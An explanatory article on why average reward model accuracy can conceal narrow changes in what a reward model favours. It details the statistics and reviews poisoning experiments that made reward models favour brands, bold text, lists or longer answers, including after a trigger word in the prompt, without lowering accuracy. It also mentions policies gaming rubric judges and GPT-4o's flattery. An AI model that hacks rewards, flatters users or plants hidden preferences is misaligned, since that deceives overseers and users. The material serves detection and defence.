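# Why aggregate reward model accuracy conceals narrow shifts in what is rewarded

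## How reward models are trained and scored

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers train chatbots to give answers that score highly, and they usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of test cases in which it gives the better of two answers the higher score. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added a small number of examples to the training data of reward models so that the models would favour answers that praised or attacked a chosen brand or group. Average accuracy on ordinary test cases stayed at 71.8%, but the reward models learned to score those answers above the ones people had picked as better.

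### Learning scores from pairs

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label for which answer is better. The label can come from a paid annotator, forum votes or another language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says a human label costs a dollar or more and a machine label less than a cent. Even when annotators grade answers on a scale, developers mostly reduce the grades to "better" and "worse". The pair then doesn't record how much better the winning answer was or why it won. If a correct answer with a bulleted list wins, the data doesn't show whether it won because it was correct or because of the list.

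To turn labels into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and whose classic use is to rank competitors from the results of their matches. It gives every answer a score r and sets the chance that answer a beats answer b at

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. Training then minimizes a loss, which for one pair is

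loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle, and the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer labelled "better" and 0.4 to the other. The lead is 0.8, the predicted probability that the first answer is better is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. In both cases, training raises the score of the "better" answer relative to the other, with a strength equal to the probability the model gives to the wrong order, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart even when a pair is already in the right order, but more weakly as the lead grows.

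In a typical preference dataset, each answer is compared with only one other answer, once, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They contrast this with a public arena in which people compare chatbots, which has more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A single comparison is not enough to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the reward model has to rely on features that answers share. This lets it score answers that no annotator has seen, but it also means that any feature that tends to appear in preferred answers can raise the score, even if it isn't why annotators preferred them.

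Sun and colleagues also state the formula's assumptions about annotators. Each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two answers follows a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, which is the same for every pair. A preference that most annotators share, such as one for long answers, breaks that assumption. It does not average out, so it becomes part of the fitted score as if it were quality.

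The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both kettle answers' scores, which makes them 101.2 and 100.4, does not change the probability or the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that adding any constant that depends only on the prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Scores of 1.2 on the kettle question and 0.9 on a tax question therefore do not show that the kettle answer is better.

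That is mostly harmless, since developers use reward models to compare answers to the same prompt. It is less harmless when a bonus for mentioning a certain brand cancels in the same way. If both answers in every training pair mention the brand, or neither does, the bonus drops out of every difference, so the labels don't determine its size. The trained network will still assign some value to the brand as a by-product of whatever else it learned, and no pair in the data corrects that value.

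### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench 2

Given n test pairs that the reward model did not train on, pairwise accuracy is

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[ r(xᵢ, betterᵢ) > r(xᵢ, worseᵢ) ],

where xᵢ is the prompt of pair i and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Coin-flipping gets 50%. Ai2's *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models, from the Allen Institute for AI, used this rule: a pair is a win if the answer with the "better" label gets the higher score.

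The kettle pair is a win with a lead of 0.8, and it would count the same with a lead of 0.01 or 8. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that accuracy depends on how the reward model ranks answers, not on how far apart it scores them. The paper also defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of answer pairs, so the same reward model can have different accuracies on different test sets.

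Noise in the labels also limits accuracy. If 69% of annotators prefer the first kettle answer, even a perfect reward model will disagree with the label on 31% of such pairs. An accuracy of 71.8% may reflect disagreement among annotators as much as a weak reward model.

Current benchmarks are more elaborate than a set of pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six subsets, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real chats with language models. Outside the Ties subset, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model earns the point only if it gives the good answer the highest score, so chance level is 25%. The last two columns of the table show results for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a conventional reward model, and Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose language model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act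 as a judge.

| Subset | Prompts | What sets the good answer apart | INF-ORM | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It is free of the factual errors in the others | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that the others fulfil | 96.4 | 89.5 |
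| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user put | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are equally valid, such as the colours of the rainbow | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Headline score | 1,865 | | 76.5 | 76.5 |

The Ties subset has its own scoring rule. Part of the score depends on whether the reward model scores every valid answer above every invalid one, and part on whether the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" when both are valid loses credit, so Ties is the only subset where the size of a score difference matters.

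The headline score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so one prompt in the instruction-following subset moves it by about 0.10 percentage points and one prompt in Focus by about 0.03. The average also hides differences between subsets. The two systems in the table have the same headline score, but one scores 8.6 points higher on Factuality and the other 6.9 points higher on Safety. The full table shows these differences. But Malik and colleagues divided their prompts by skill, and no row separately measures whether a reward model has learned to prefer a brand name, a warm tone or bullet points.

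### From scores to a trained policy

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, and its state before this stage the reference policy. Policy optimization runs in a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this can end in repeated text, sudden changes of language or strings of special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts x, becomes

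average of r(x, y) over answers y from π − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy. An answer that has become ten times more likely than it was under the reference policy contributes log 10, or about 2.3. With λ at 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used in their main training runs, this lowers the reward by about 0.12 points. Most systems that train on human preferences still used such a penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

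Best-of-N is simpler. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward:

y* = the answer among y₁, …, y_N with the largest r(x, y).

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged and does the extra computation when the user sends a prompt. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling, typically after sampling 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. RewardBench 2 scores track best-of-N results closely but are a much rougher guide to the results of policy optimization.

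Both procedures compare answers to the same prompt, so a constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out, as it does in training. A bonus for naming a brand still matters because the policy can write some answers that name the brand and others that don't. The bonus then favors those that do, even if no training pair contained both kinds of answer.

By 2026 many rewards no longer come from a Bradley–Terry model. For tasks without a checkable answer, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes it as standard practice to have a language model grade each response against a rubric, a list of written criteria for that prompt. The rubric is still a stand-in for quality. In the paper's experiments on medical and science questions, policies learned to satisfy the judge that graded them in training without writing better responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement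 Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise.

The bias term includes tendencies such as favoring wordy or flattering answers, and it becomes part of the reward. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but more bias. More data reduces the effect of noise, but not of a bias that recurs in every label.

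Companies also use feedback from their users as a reward. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT answers among the company's training signals. A click rates one answer rather than ranking a pair, and a rubric judge may score answers on a scale. Developers would measure these signals' overall agreement with a trusted verdict instead of their pairwise accuracy. That agreement figure is also an average, so it could hide narrow shifts in what is rewarded.

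### Narrow shifts and where they come from

A narrow shift is a change in what a reward model favours that affects only one trait of answers or one kind of prompt. In the simplest case, answers with the trait gain a fixed bonus b and all other scores stay the same. If the weaker kettle answer, which scored 0.4, names a brand of descaler, a bonus of b = 0.5 raises its score to 0.9. This is still below the other answer's 1.2, so the accuracy test doesn't detect the shift. With b = 1, the weaker answer reaches 1.4 and outscores the other. Real shifts are more complicated, since a reward model may favour a brand only in cooking questions, or a cheerful tone only when the user sounds upset.

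To look for such a shift, a tester needs a slice, which is a subset of test cases that share a stated property. Each subset of RewardBench 2 is a slice by type of task. Other examples are medical questions and pairs in which exactly one answer contains a list, which can occur in any type of task. Only these list pairs can test whether a reward model adds a bonus for lists, because a bonus given to both answers doesn't change the difference between their scores. A benchmark may contain very few such pairs, or none.

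Tampering with training data can cause a narrow shift in what a reward model rewards. Many developers train on public preference datasets, and an outsider who wants to promote something can add preference pairs to them, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did in their experiment. The attacker has reason to leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, since a drop in accuracy would reveal the attack.

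The shift can also be unintentional. Preference data contain spurious correlations, in which a trait is associated with the "better" label for reasons other than making answers better. If annotators tend to reward a supportive manner, and supportive answers also agree with the user, the reward model can learn to reward agreement. Test pairs from the same annotators will usually contain the same correlation, so learning it may make the reward model look more accurate.

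A developer can also shift what is rewarded without changing the reward model, by adding a second signal. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a later post in which the company wrote that its changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. Suppose the reward model gives a frank answer 1.2 and a flattering one 0.4, while a new click-based signal gives them 0.2 and 1.4. Averaging the two signals gives the frank answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.9, so training now favours flattery. Because the reward model itself has not changed, its score on an accuracy test would stay the same.

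## How an average hides a change in a small group of cases

Divide a test set into slices that do not overlap, such as medical questions, coding questions and everything else. If slice k makes up a share pₖ of the pairs, and the reward model gets a share aₖ of that slice right, then

accuracy = Σ pₖaₖ,

where the shares pₖ add up to 1. Each slice counts in proportion to its size. If accuracy changes by δ in one slice of share p and stays the same everywhere else, the total changes by pδ. When a slice makes up 1 pair in 200, even a fall from all right to all wrong lowers the total by only half a percentage point.

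### Seven lost pairs out of 2,000

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 2,000 preference pairs and it gets 1,800 right, or 90%. In ten of the pairs, the worse answer recommends a certain brand, and the model gets nine of those right. The developer then retrains the model on new data, and it starts to favour the brand. It now gets only two of the ten right, while its results on the other 1,990 pairs stay the same. Accuracy on those ten pairs has fallen by 70 points, from 90% to 20%, but because they make up only 0.5% of the test set, total accuracy has fallen by 0.005 × 70 = 0.35 points, to 89.65%.

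A fall of that size looks like chance. The 2,000 pairs are a sample from all the pairs that the developer could have collected, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting next to every score:

standard error = √(accuracy · (1 − accuracy) / n).

With an accuracy of 0.9 and n = 2,000, it is about 0.67 points, so the fall is only about half a standard error.

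Comparing the two versions pair by pair is far more sensitive, because most pairs come out the same way both times. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. If the changes were random, each would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of seven changes all going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. This is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the test detects the shift even though the developer has never heard of the brand.

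But retraining rarely leaves everything else alone. Suppose it also turns 60 other pairs from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 89.65%, but there are now 67 losses and 60 gains. For numbers this large, McNemar's test uses

z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains) = 7 / √127 ≈ 0.6.

A result needs a z of at least 1.96 to pass the 0.05 threshold, and chance alone would produce a gap of seven or more over half the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for how many test cases a paired comparison needs:

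N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²,

where δ is the change in total accuracy and σ² is the variance of the change on a single pair. The 1.96 allows a 5% rate of false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a 0.35-point fall amid this much flipping, N comes to about 40,700 pairs.

The ten brand pairs alone still show seven losses and no gains, and the probability is still 0.016, so the change is hidden only in the total. To find it, the developer has to think of checking that brand, and anyone who checks hundreds of slices must correct for the ones that look bad by chance.

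### How much retraining changes by itself

The 120 random flips in the example are 6% of the pairs, and experiments with repeated training suggest that some background change is normal. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. On the two tasks with human preference pairs, summaries and helpful dialogue, accuracy varied between the 25 models with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points, so a new seed could cause a fall of 0.35 points. The scores varied much more. When two of these models started from different pretrained versions of the language model and each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

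The background of flips from retraining alone also differs between slices. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and ran them on the first version of RewardBench. For each pair, they measured how much the better answer's lead varied across the ten models, with scores running from 1 to 20. The median variance was 1.38 on the chat subset (a standard deviation of about 1.2 points) and 0.01 on the reasoning subset (about 0.1 points). A new seed can easily reverse a chat pair with a lead of half a point, while a reasoning pair with the same lead would usually keep its order. A developer can measure this background by retraining on the old data with a new seed and counting the flips.

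### A slice with too few test cases

A slice that is missing from the test set has no effect on accuracy at all. If a slice has share p among the cases the developer could draw, then n random draws miss it completely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

The developer needs about 3/p random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one from the slice, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. For a slice of 0.1%, that means 3,000 cases, and a test set of 2,000 would miss the slice about 14% of the time. A slice this small still matters in use, since 0.1% of a million conversations is a thousand.

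One case is too few to measure anything. Even five pairs are too few for McNemar's test, because five losses out of five have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the threshold. Six losses out of six is the smallest result that passes. Smaller falls need more pairs. To detect a fall from 90% to 70% with 80% power, when the old and new models score separate sets of pairs, each model needs

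n = [1.96 · √(2 · 0.8 · 0.2) + 0.84 · √(0.9 · 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.3)]² / 0.2² ≈ 62

pairs from the slice, where 0.8 is the average of the two accuracies. If both models score the same pairs, fewer are enough. With a correlation of 0.3 between their results, Kotawala's formula gives about 43. But collecting 62 pairs from a 0.1% slice by random sampling takes about 62,000 pairs in total, so for rare slices a developer has to look for cases deliberately or write them.

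These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Miller analysed a reading test in which many questions were about the same passage, and the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave. Similarly, 62 brand pairs written from five templates would carry less information than 62 unrelated pairs.

### Losses that gains cancel

Suppose the retrained model again gets seven fewer of the ten brand pairs right, but also gets 167 of 200 coding pairs right, up from 160. Its total is still 1,800 right out of 2,000. This is likely in practice, since developers usually retrain a model to make it better at something.

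This is common in tests of language models that answer questions rather than score answers. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had one language model rewrite the instructions given to another, and reported the net change (gains minus losses) and the churn (gains plus losses). On 49 questions about the legal rule on hearsay, GPT-4o-mini gained eight correct answers and lost nine, so its total fell by one while 17 outcomes changed, more than a third of the test. In the brand example with random flips, the net change is −7 and the churn is 127.

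Some changes on individual questions are just randomness in the answers. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, removed most of this randomness by asking successive OpenAI models each of 900 questions 50 times per model. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but 11.3% of the questions reliably improved and 8.3% reliably got worse. When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the results between the two models, the same procedure found no changes, so sampling noise does not explain the losses.

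Gains and losses can also cancel inside a single slice. Take 100 pairs in which exactly one answer contains a list, and suppose that retraining gives the reward model a bonus for lists:

| Which answer has the list | Pairs | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 50 | 35 | 46 |
| The worse one | 50 | 35 | 24 |
| Both groups together | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The bonus corrects the ranking in 11 pairs where the better answer has the list and makes it wrong in 11 where the worse answer has it. A developer who suspected that lists affected the reward and measured accuracy on all 100 pairs would find no change. The shift appears only when the pairs are split by which answer has the list.

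### Scores that change size but keep their order

In the kettle example, a bonus of 0.5 for naming a brand left accuracy unchanged because the better answer, which didn't name one, led by 0.8. If the better answer had named the brand, its lead would have grown, again with no effect on accuracy. The bonus exists in both cases, and it would determine which of two new answers scores higher if they were nearly equal in quality and only one named a brand.

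How many pairs a given bonus reverses depends on how many have close scores. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, plotted the score margins that several reward models gave on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers and found them clustered around zero. When GPT-4 graded a subset of the same data, the differences in quality were spread much more widely. With so many close pairs, even a small bonus would reverse some. A new random seed is also most likely to reverse these pairs, so having more of them increases noise as well as sensitivity to the bonus.

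Razin and colleagues took the scores that served as the true reward in their experiment and squeezed them closer together without changing their order, which produced a reward model with 100% accuracy. A language model trained on it improved more slowly than with reward models that correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. Policy optimization responds to the size of score differences as well as their order. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

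### Disagreement over the labels

Besides limiting the accuracy that even a perfect reward model can reach, disagreement among annotators makes a fall in accuracy look smaller. Qin and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% among the annotators for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Assume for simplicity that every pair has one right label and that each annotator independently picks it with the same probability c. Two annotators then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which equals 0.726 when c is about 0.84. So a single annotator's label is wrong about 16% of the time. If e is that error rate, then

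measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) · true accuracy.

With e = 0.16, a perfect reward model scores 84%, and every measured fall in accuracy is about a third smaller than the true fall. The 0.35-point fall in the brand example becomes about 0.24 points. The standard error also grows, because it is larger for accuracies nearer 50%. Qin and colleagues' reward models scored between 59% and 72% on human labels, and at 72% the standard error on 2,000 pairs is 1.0 points instead of 0.67.

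Wrong labels also weaken the paired test. If one of the seven brand pairs that flipped has the wrong label, its flip counts as a gain. Six losses and one gain give a p-value of 0.125, so the result is no longer significant, even without random flips elsewhere.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Researchers testing medical classifiers met this problem before reward models were widely used. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognized subsets of cases which can affect a model's training, its performance and patient outcomes. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan, and a model can do well on the common kinds while missing a rare one.

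Their most serious example concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can be fatal if untreated. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than one without it. AUC is closely related to pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. A published model had an AUC of 0.87 on pneumothorax overall. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already receiving treatment.

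In a second dataset, a model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, a less common type, and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that were hard to see. At these rates, the model missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, so 13% of the cases accounted for more than half of the misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subsets: labelling them in advance, having an expert look for patterns in the errors, and grouping images automatically by the model's internal features. On the chest X-rays, the automatic method separated a group with many errors, where 17% of the images had drains, from one with few errors, where 84% did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it failed to separate the subsets the radiologist had found. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason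 that later versions of this method can also fail. Training leads a network to discard details irrelevant to its task, so differences in how an image was taken may barely affect its features even when they cause errors.

Testing on subsets has since become standard advice in medicine. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes it as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Subset testing depends on records that identify the subsets, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the information developers have. Similarly, a reward model's test set may record that a question is about cooking but not which answer names a brand.

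### What an average is good for

Average accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently. Part of the reason may be that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to errors that do more damage in training. Their weighted measures usually predicted policy performance better than accuracy did, although the correlation was still sometimes weak.

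Small gaps between average scores are unreliable even for ranking ordinary language models. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were too small for a test of that size to detect with 80% power. In another public comparison, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

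An average works well when models differ broadly. If accuracy changes by δ in every slice, the average also changes by δ, and random flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, reward models for summaries averaged 65.8% accuracy at 220 million parameters and 71.4% at 3 billion. This 5.6-point gap is at least seven times the standard deviation between seeds, and a developer with 2,000 test pairs for each model could expect it to be nearly four standard errors wide.

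## Experiments that changed one preference and left accuracy intact

Several research groups have created narrow shifts on purpose. They train one reward model on an ordinary preference dataset and a second on a copy with a small share of the pairs added or relabelled. Then they compare the two models on ordinary test pairs and on pairs that expose the targeted preference. Most of these experiments imitate an attacker who tampers with the training data, which is known as data poisoning. They are also relevant to accidental shifts, because the researchers know what they changed and can check whether the change shows up in accuracy.

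### Six names in two public datasets

In the most detailed of the early experiments, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) made reward models favour praise or criticism of a chosen name. They used a helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of paired Reddit replies labelled by users' votes. The first had about 44,000 training pairs and the second about 349,000. The names were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. With praise and criticism for each name, that made 12 altered reward models per dataset. They added pairs equal to 4.6% of the original HH-RLHF pairs and 1.0% of the SHP pairs.

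| Percentage of test pairs | HH-RLHF, original data | HH-RLHF, altered data | SHP, original data | SHP, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs in which the better answer wins | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Pairs in which the target answer beats the answer people preferred | 22.2 | 87.8 | 64.7 | 89.8 |

To make each target answer in the second row, PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrote the answer people had preferred so that it mentioned the name in the chosen tone. The reward models had not trained on this kind of comparison, so the preference carried over to new pairings. On SHP, the unaltered reward model already chose the rewrites 64.7% of the time, perhaps because it scored a language model's prose above that of Reddit users. The added data therefore raised the rate by 25 points on SHP, compared with 66 points on HH-RLHF.

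Accuracy was steady in most of the individual models as well as on average. On SHP, whose 18,409 test pairs give a standard error of about 0.3 points, 11 of the 12 altered models scored within 0.4 points of the unaltered one. The exception, the model that favoured criticism of Planned Parenthood, scored one point lower. It also had the weakest target preference of the 12, at 80.4%, so a developer who investigated only models with a visible drop in accuracy would have missed the 11 that had shifted more.

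Length could explain part of the result, since working in a name tends to make an answer longer. A rule that always picks the longer answer would choose the target answer in 76.8% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 56.8% of the SHP pairs. The altered models chose it much more often, especially on SHP. Baumgärtner and colleagues also replaced each name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or BP for Shell. The share of pairs in which the models chose the target answer fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP, so the name itself mattered, but some of the preference remained. The HH-RLHF model that favoured praise of Coca-Cola chose the target answer 97.0% of the time, and still chose it 86.4% of the time when Pepsi replaced Coca-Cola. Some of the remaining preference may be for the way PaLM 2 works a brand into an answer, because PaLM 2 wrote both the added training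 answers and the test answers.

Smaller additions had weaker and less specific effects. With half as many added pairs on HH-RLHF, the target answer won 86.2% of the time and ordinary accuracy was 71.9%, but the reward model mostly failed to distinguish praise from criticism and tended to favour any answer that mentioned the name. With about 0.6% added to SHP, the target answer won 78.7% of the time and ordinary accuracy was 72.8%.

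### From the reward model to the policy

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model against the altered reward models, using three rounds of rejection sampling with 32 answers per prompt. With the HH-RLHF reward model that favoured praise of Antifa, the share of answers containing such praise rose from 9.2% before training to 53.1%, 97.2% and 100% after successive rounds. The preference grew because each round built on the policy produced by the last. By the end, the language model praised Antifa even in answers to unrelated questions.

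Across both datasets, the target behaviour took hold in 18 of 24 cases, meaning it kept growing and reached at least 10% of answers. In one of the six failures, the SHP reward model for praise of Coca-Cola chose the target answer in 94.0% of test pairs, yet after three rounds only 6.1% of the policy's answers praised the drink, up from 3.2%. Best-of-N can only select answers that the policy writes. The target behaviour took hold in every case where the starting policy produced it more than 5.3% of the time.

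However, the starting policy had also trained on the added answers, so it probably mentioned the names more often than an untouched language model would have. To separate this influence from the reward model's, Baumgärtner and colleagues had an unaltered reward model choose among the same answers. That model rarely picked an answer with the target name until most of the answers contained it, which suggests that the altered reward model drove the early growth. The researchers propose taking the data for the two training stages from different sources.

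### Bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied formatting, which, unlike a brand name, doesn't change what an answer is about. They started from a public dataset called UltraFeedback, removed the answers that used the format being studied, and trained a reward model from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They then added small numbers of pairs in which the formatted answer was labelled better. To measure the effect, they used 200 test pairs per format, each containing the same answer with and without the format. A reward model with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time.

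| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins (%) | List version wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5 |

For lists, most of the effect came with the first 0.14%, while for bold text it came between 0.35% and 0.70%. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is up to 3.5 points, so the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could be chance, but the rise to 88.0% could not. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs.

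Zhang and colleagues report these win rates without giving accuracy on ordinary pairs, so this experiment does not directly show that accuracy held. Their count of formats in the first version of RewardBench suggests that accuracy could have changed only slightly. In the benchmark's Chat category, 1.44% of pairs had bold text in only the better answer, and none had it in only the worse answer. A bonus for bold text could therefore only have raised the Chat score. In the other three categories, at most about 0.5% of pairs had bold text in just one answer.

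The altered reward models also changed the policies trained with them. One training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without scoring its answers during training. The reward model formed each pair by picking the best and worst of five answers the policy had already generated. After DPO, the policy used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had been trained without added pairs. Adding bold pairs to the reward model's data further increased the policy's use of bold text.

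The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with repeated rounds of DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One round of repeated DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds produced more.

### Removing a preference

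If a preference can appear without changing accuracy, removing it should also leave accuracy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues trained another reward model on UltraFeedback without filtering out any formats. It chose the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. A training method that separates the effect of format from the rest of the score lowered those figures to 50.5% and 53.0%.

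On RewardBench, the two reward models were close in three of four categories. Chat went from 98.3% to 97.2%, Chat Hard from 71.4% to 72.8% and Safety from 83.1% to 82.9%. Reasoning rose from 85.1% to 89.7%, a real difference, but it would hardly lead anyone to suspect bold text. These scores leave out the pairs in which only one answer had the format, so they show the results of a benchmark that doesn't cover the trait. Deleting every pair with a formatted answer worked less well. It removed 57% of the data, and all four scores fell.

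In *RewardExplainer* (2026), fine-tuning three other reward models against particular biases improved their results on two bias benchmarks more than fine-tuning them on the same amount of general preference data did. Their scores on JudgeBench, a more general test, stayed broadly comparable.

### When a subset score shows the change

Some targeted changes are easy to see. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about safety. They then swapped the labels on the small share of pairs that most clearly rewarded safe behaviour and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives accuracy on the Safety and Chat categories of RewardBench.

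| Labels swapped | 1B, Safety | 1B, Chat | 3B, Safety | 3B, Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 | 90.8 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping about 500 labels lowered the smaller model's Safety score by 9 points. When Shi and colleagues swapped 5% of the labels at random instead, the pattern reversed, with Safety staying at 92.8% for the smaller model and 93.9% for the larger, while Chat fell to about 84% for both. The damage depended on which labels were wrong, so a developer can't predict it from the error rate alone.

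A developer who checked only the Chat score would have missed the targeted change, but one who checked Safety would have seen it immediately. Even the average of the two categories falls by almost 5 points at the smallest dose. The shift is visible because it affects a whole skill and RewardBench already tested that skill separately.

### Preferences that depend on a word in the prompt

A category score can also miss a change within that category. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) relabelled 5% of the pairs in a safety dataset to make a 7-billion-parameter reward model favour longer answers. The share of test pairs in which the longer answer scored higher rose from 41.5% to 50.2%, while accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 69.9% to 69.0%.

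They also tried to confine the preference to prompts containing the word "How". On those prompts, the longer answer won 64.8% of the time, up from 32.9%. On all other prompts, its win rate rose only from 43.6% to 44.3%. Safety accuracy fell by almost 11 points on the "How" prompts and rose slightly elsewhere. Since fewer than a quarter of the prompts in the dataset contained the word, the overall fall would be under 3 points. A developer would see the full drop only after splitting the safety pairs by a word that has no obvious connection with safety.

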